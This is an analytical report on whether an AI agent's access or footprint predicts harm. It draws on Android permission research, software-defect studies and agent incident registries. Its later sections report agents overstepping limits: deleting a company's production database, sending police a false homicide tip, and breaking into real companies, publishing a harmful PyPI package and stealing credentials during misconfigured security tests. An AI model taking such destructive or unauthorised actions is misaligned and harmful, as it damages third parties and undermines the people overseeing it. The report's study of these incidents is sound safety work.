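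The permission list also doesn't limit malware that uses root exploits to take full control of a phone. The reachable set for such malware is the whole phone. In *A Survey of Mobile Malware in the Wild*, Felt, Finifter and colleagues found that four of the 46 pieces of malware they examined used root exploits. In the larger sample that Wang and colleagues used, 36.7% had them.

An app's access can grow after the user approves it, even without an exploit. Android groups related permissions, such as those for reading and changing contacts. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) analyzes 19.3 million app packages and tests whether an app with one permission in a group can gain another through an update without asking the user again. If it can, a count of permissions at installation will understate the app's later access.

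### Files touched by a change

Research on software defects has a closer equivalent to an agent's footprint. When programmers change a program, the version control system records every file they modified. Later bug reports show which changes caused bugs.

In *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000), Audris Mockus and David Weiss estimated the probability that each change to the software of a large telephone exchange would cause a failure. Their predictors included the number of lines added and deleted, the programmer's experience, the purpose of the change, and the number of files, modules and subsystems it touched, which they called diffusion. Diffusion and experience were essential for predicting failures.

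Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues tested the idea on six open-source and five commercial projects in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, published in 2013. They used 14 properties of each change, four of which describe its breadth. Three are plain counts of subsystems, directories and files. The fourth is entropy, which measures how evenly the edits are spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, summed over every file the change touches

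where p is the share of the edited lines in that file. If a change spreads its edits evenly over four files, its entropy is 2 bits. If 97% of the edits are in one file and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, although the plain count is four in both cases. An agent's footprint could be refined in the same way, to distinguish an assistant that works in one database and glances at three others from one that edits all four heavily.

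The models of Kamei and colleagues classified 68% of changes correctly and caught 64% of those that introduced defects. Accuracy is hard to interpret on its own, because if only 10% of changes were faulty, a model that labelled every change safe would be 90% accurate and catch nothing. More usefully, the models could help reviewers find 35% of the faulty changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect everything, compared with about 20% if they reviewed changes in random order. The improvement is worthwhile, but it comes from all the properties together, so it doesn't show how much breadth contributes.

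The way researchers identify faulty changes may exaggerate the effect of breadth. They usually start from a bug fix and trace the corrected lines back to the change that last edited them. A change that edits many lines in many files is more likely to be identified as the cause, sometimes wrongly.

In 2016, Yibiao Yang and colleagues ranked software changes by one property at a time, such as the number of files touched, and put the lowest values first. For a fixed amount of reviewing, reviewers would find more faulty changes by following many of these simple rankings than by following trained models. Narrow changes aren't necessarily more dangerous, but they tend to be short, so a reviewer can check many of them in the time that one broad change takes. A firm with only a few hours to review agents' work might therefore find more mistakes by skipping the runs with the largest footprints, though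 it could miss the worst ones.

The predictors also lose accuracy over time. In *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (2018), Shane McIntosh and Kamei studied 37,524 changes in two fast-moving projects, Qt and OpenStack. The models were considerably less accurate one year after training, and the importance of properties such as size kept shifting. Agents are changing faster than either project did, so a link between footprint and mistakes measured on one year's agents may not hold for the next year's.

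### Breadth or size

Changes that touch many files also tend to be long, and long changes have more room for mistakes. Suppose that 2% of short changes and 10% of long ones are faulty, however many files they touch. If 90% of narrow changes are short and 90% of broad changes are long, the fault rates will be

narrow: 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%

broad: 0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.2%

Broad changes look more than three times as risky, although breadth has no effect at all in this example.

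Khaled El Emam and colleagues found a real case of this in 2001, when they examined measures of program design in a telecommunications system. Several of the measures predicted which parts of the program had faults, but none did once they compared parts of similar size.

Adjusting for size can also go too far. If a change is long because it had to touch twenty files, comparing it only with other long changes hides part of the effect of breadth. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose. The raw count is enough for deciding which changes to review first, since it points to faulty changes whatever the reason. But anyone hoping to reduce faults by limiting breadth needs to know that breadth causes them. For example, splitting a twenty-file change into twenty single-file changes would lower each count to one but leave the program with the same edits.

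The same applies to agents, since heavier use may explain both broad access and frequent incidents, as it may have in Teleport's survey. A firm could reduce an agent's potential reach by removing access it never uses, and still have as many incidents as before.

### Pull requests by coding agents

Coding agents, like human programmers, submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, a study from early 2026, examined about 33,000 pull requests by five coding agents. Those that maintainers did not accept tended to contain more edits, change more files and fail the project's automated tests.

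This agrees with the older research, but rejection is a weaker outcome measure than a defect. Maintainers can see how many files a pull request touches and may reject a broad one because they have no time to read it. The number of files would then predict rejection even if the code had no defects. The type of work also matters, since agents did best on documentation and worst on bug fixes and performance improvements. A better test would compare accepted pull requests of similar length and purpose and check which ones later had to be reverted or repaired.

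Even if breadth predicts such repairs, the result would apply only to the footprint, so it could not show whether granting less access would have prevented any mistakes. The footprint of a code change is known early enough to act on, because a reviewer can still reject the change before anyone uses it, whereas an email has already been sent by the time it appears in the log.

### Whether something goes wrong, and how badly

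Nearly all of these studies predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether an app is malicious or whether a change introduced a defect. A misspelling on a button and a fault that shuts down a telephone exchange can each count as one defect, and malware that shows unwanted advertisements can have the same label as malware that empties a bank account.

DroidRisk's formula multiplies likelihood by impact, but its impact values don't measure severity, because Wang and colleagues had no data on how much harm any permission had caused. They set the impact of ordinary permissions to 1, tried different values for those that Android classes as dangerous, and kept 1.5 because it best separated malicious apps from harmless ones. That value makes the formula better at recognising malware, but it doesn't mean that misusing a dangerous permission does one and a half times as much harm as misusing an ordinary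 one.

A measure can predict faults well and still rank changes in the wrong order by loss. Suppose a company makes 100 broad changes to its website, of which 20 are faulty, and each fault costs $1,000 to fix. It also makes 100 narrow changes to its payment system, of which 5 are faulty, and each fault costs $10,000 to fix. Counting the files touched would correctly rank the website changes as more likely to be faulty, but their faults cost $20,000 in total, while the payment faults cost $50,000.

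A low permission count can also understate the harm an Android app could do. About 95 of the 1,260 malicious apps requested four permissions or fewer, and an app needs only one permission to send text messages to a premium-rate number at its user's expense.

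## What incident records show

Incident reports, unlike the studies of apps and code changes, usually start from harm that an agent has caused or shown it could cause. They therefore tend to describe the harm in detail and the agent's access in one sentence, if at all.

### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases of AI incidents don't consistently record what an agent did or which tools it had. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compiled a database for agents, with 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and news reports, and merged 115 duplicates. Every record had to include a quotation from a source they could open, which shows that somebody made a claim but not that it is true. They declare a conflict of interest because their employer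 sells security products for agents.

Each record includes who acted and whether a real party suffered a consequence. The agent acted in 380 records. In the others, the AI system was the target (69), a person acted on its output (36), or someone only drew a response out of it (2). A real party suffered a consequence in 124 of the 380. For example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, which counts as realised harm. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but that doesn't count because nobody documented harm to a customer.

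Whether a record involves harm depends mostly on how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Nobody can use the registry to test whether agents with broader access do more harm. The field for the tools an agent could use reads "unknown" in all 487 records, and too few sources describe the agent's authority, the reversibility of the damage or the financial loss for Kumar and colleagues to analyse those either. The number of records doesn't measure the scale of harm, since a malware campaign with thousands of victims and an event with one victim each get one record.

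Kumar and colleagues compared levels of autonomy, and their result shows how the mix of record types could distort a similar comparison of reach. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those about assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. But 76 of the 83 records about assistants were vulnerability disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. The gap nearly disappears among attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, where harm occurred in 6 of 7 records about assistants and 30 of 33 about fully autonomous systems.

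### Damage on a single computer

A narrower collection has better information on recovery and detection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing the files on a user's computer. Of these, 207 involved confirmed harm by the agent or a demonstrated attack. The percentages below exclude reports that lacked the relevant information.

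| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Overwrote or changed files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | Inside the project 58%, outside it 42% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |
| When did the user notice? | At once 83%, later 10%, never 8% |

Nearly all of these agents could reach only one system, yet 40% of the reports describe damage that the user could not fully repair. In one case an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many computers that character also stands for the user's home directory, and the agent deleted the whole directory.

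The 40% figure covers only reported incidents, and people have little reason to post about a file they restored in a minute. In agents' ordinary work, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. The table also gives location and recovery separately, so it can't show whether harm outside the project was harder to undo.

### One deleted volume

Jarmak describes an agent that deleted an unnamed company's database in nine seconds. The company appears to be PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

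On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the software for trying out changes. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. That volume held the production database and its backups. The agent used an access token that Crane had created for managing web domains. Crane had not known that the token gave access to the company's entire Railway account.

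The agent directly changed one system, the same number as agent B in the earlier comparison. It never touched the rental firms' systems, but the next morning customers arrived to collect cars and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote this a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway could not yet say whether it could recover the data. Railway did recover it: Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. These reports supersede Jarmak's statement that the firm could not recover the backups. The deletion therefore severely disrupted PocketOS and its customers but did not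 cause a permanent loss of data.

Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable. If the off-site copy saved the data, the case supports the earlier point that a backup matters most when the agent can't reach it.

The case also shows how hard it can be to tell whether an action is reversible. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee told another customer, whose volume had disappeared on 13 April, that the same type of deletion was immediate and permanent. An assessor would reasonably have called the action irreversible that month. PocketOS's deletion turned out to be reversible, and Railway has since added a 48-hour delay during which any customer can undo a deletion of this type.

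Incident databases may not keep up with such changes. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry dated 27 April with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". The AI Incident Database entry mentions that Railway helped recover the data. A researcher who graded severity from these summaries could give the same event two different grades.

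Crane writes that every Railway token had full access, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed but that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. In both accounts, the agent's owner did not know what the agent could reach, so even an honest owner would have filled in a scoring form incorrectly.

### Many websites and a false tip

An agent with a web browser can reach far more systems than the PocketOS agent could. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes actions Claude models took on real websites during tests and internal work. Among other things, the models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server, and obtained data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world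 impact".

One incident involved the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

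Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and pointed out that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

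Anthropic's word "minimal" is compatible with the police's complaint. No investigator lost time on this tip, so its direct effect was close to zero. But the police also objected to a company's software sending false information to law enforcement at all, and to how long it took anyone to notice.

The direct effect was small partly because of the spam label. If the same words had reached a detective, someone might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist. The agent's reach and action would have been the same in both cases, so any measurement taken on the agent's side would have given the same result.

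### Tests that were connected to the internet

In the cases that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, the documentation understated how far the agents could reach. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told them in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. A count of reachable external systems based on the documentation would have been zero, but the actual number had no practical limit.

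Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what three of the models reached:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, in four separate runs. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in the public registry PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.
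- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

It is more informative to compare these three models with each other than with PocketOS, because they had the same kind of task and the same faulty isolation. The internal model contacted about 9,000 targets and Opus 4.7 attacked one company, but Anthropic wrote in July that the most serious impact came from Opus 4.7. Almost all of the 9,000 contacts were scans, which do little damage by themselves. If we count only companies whose systems the model entered, the total is one for each of these two models, and we still can't tell from that count which did more harm.

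In the Mythos 5 case, the 15 systems installed the package themselves, and the model had no information that the security company existed until one of them installed it. A log of the model's own actions would show an upload to one registry, so a footprint based on that log would omit most of the systems the model affected. Those systems were in the reachable set, because the package could have affected anyone who installs packages from PyPI.

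In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which the July search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems. Anthropic also reported in September that Opus 4.7, in one of the incidents already known, had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account did not include any deletions.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to operational failures, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and that they had acted recklessly. Both explanations matter for prevention, but a sealed test environment would have stopped the incidents whatever the models believed. Anthropic notes that checking every internet path beforehand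 would have revealed the problem sooner. Measuring reach is useful here when it is done by trying to connect to outside systems from the agent's machine, rather than by copying a number from a settings file.

People judged the harm in an Australian case much as they did in the Philadelphia one. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

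### The cases side by side

| Case | Systems touched | Type of action | Reversibility | Time to detection | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | 1 storage volume | Deletion | Seemed permanent, then reversed | Within 10 minutes | Over 30 hours of disruption for PocketOS and rental firms |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | 1 website | False statement | Police can discard the tip | Unknown; police learned after 81 days | No investigation affected; police object to the false tip and the delay |
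| Anthropic's other website cases | Several; number unknown | Forms, commands, access to restricted data | Unknown | Unknown | "Minimal", according to Anthropic |
| Opus 4.7 test | 1 company's systems | Copying and deletion | Copying cannot be undone; deletion unknown | Under 4 months | Exposed credentials and user data; cost unknown |
| Mythos 5 test | PyPI, 15 systems that ran the package, further systems of 1 company | Harmful upload, theft of credentials | Package removed; disclosure cannot be undone | About 1 hour for the package, under 4 months for the incident | Security company's systems breached; cost unknown |
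| Internal model test | About 9,000 scanned, 1 company entered | Scanning and break-in | Unknown | Under 4 months | Unknown |
| Opus 4.6 test, January 2026 | Unknown | Break-in | Unknown | About 7 months | Unknown |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | 1 portal | Break-in | Unknown | Unknown; government learned in September | Direct effects minor, according to the prime minister |

Four of the eight cases involved a single website, portal, volume or company, and the reported harm in those four ranged from a discarded message to rental firms that could not identify their own customers. The case involving by far the most systems had no reported harm beyond one break-in. These cases show that involving more systems doesn't always mean more harm. The agent's action and its target explain the differences in harm better than the number of systems does, although eight cases are too few to establish a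 general rule.

Detection times vary with whether an incident interrupts someone's work, which has little to do with its reach. Crane noticed the deletion almost at once because the product stopped working. The break-ins interrupted nobody's work, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed them. Zhong and colleagues found the same contrast on users' own computers, where the harms that users never noticed typically involved an agent sending out credentials. Any collection of incidents is therefore more likely to omit harm from disclosure than harm from deletion.

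### Missing runs

Incident records leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't show how often incidents occur per run. Suppose a registry holds 40 incidents involving agents with broad access and 10 involving agents with narrow access. If the agents with broad access completed 400,000 runs and the others 10,000, the incident rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The agents with narrow access had ten times as many incidents per run, despite having a quarter as many incidents in total.

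Unusually, Anthropic has published how many runs it searched, but the figures don't give a clear rate. In July it found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. In September it had seven among roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million, but the larger search included many transcripts unrelated to cybersecurity. Judging how dangerous the misconfiguration was would require dividing the number of harmful runs by the number of runs it connected to the internet.

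Kumar and colleagues point out that NASA, which runs a voluntary system for reporting aviation incidents, says the reports can't be used to estimate how often such incidents happen. They accept the same limit for their registry and advise against using it to rank companies or estimate the risk of deploying an agent.

### Selective disclosure

Selection can also create a false relationship between reach and harm. Suppose agents have 400 mishaps, 100 for each combination of narrow or wide reach and mild or severe harm, so reach is unrelated to severity. Suppose also that a mishap becomes public if it is wide or severe, because nobody is interested in narrow, mild ones.

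| | Mild harm | Severe harm | Severe share of public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reach | 100, none public | 100, all public | 100% |
| Wide reach | 100, all public | 100, all public | 50% |

The contrast between PocketOS and the October website cases could partly come from which incidents become public. PocketOS became widely known because the damage was severe. If its agent had deleted an empty test volume, Crane would have had nothing to write about. The website cases might have attracted much less attention if they had involved one small business instead of several government agencies. Anyone who studied only the public cases would conclude that narrow reach is more dangerous.

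Which incidents become public also depends on whether companies look for them. Anthropic began its review in July only after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might have found its own three incidents much later or not at all. A company that keeps no transcripts, or never searches them, will have fewer incidents on record than one that keeps and searches them.

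A single active researcher can have a similar effect. One website on AI security supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. None of these percentages is the true rate of harm, because the sources are not a random sample of what agents do.

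Most of the public detail also comes from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed both Cursor and Railway. Abdelwahab works for Railway, and Anthropic assessed the harm its own models had done. Outside review can help. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate the cybersecurity incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

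### Harms without a price

Harms would be hard to compare even with a complete register. PocketOS could in principle add up the refunds, the legal fees and the hours it spent rebuilding bookings. It would be much harder to count the customers who left a year later because they no longer trusted the software, or the people who never signed up because they had read about the deletion.

Public bodies may have no lost sales to count. If people stop reporting what they know because they think a police website is full of machine-written tips, a case may go unsolved, and nobody could trace that to one form that a model filled in on 18 July. The registry's field for financial loss would stay empty however carefully someone investigated. Entering zero would make the incident look harmless, and any other figure would be a guess.
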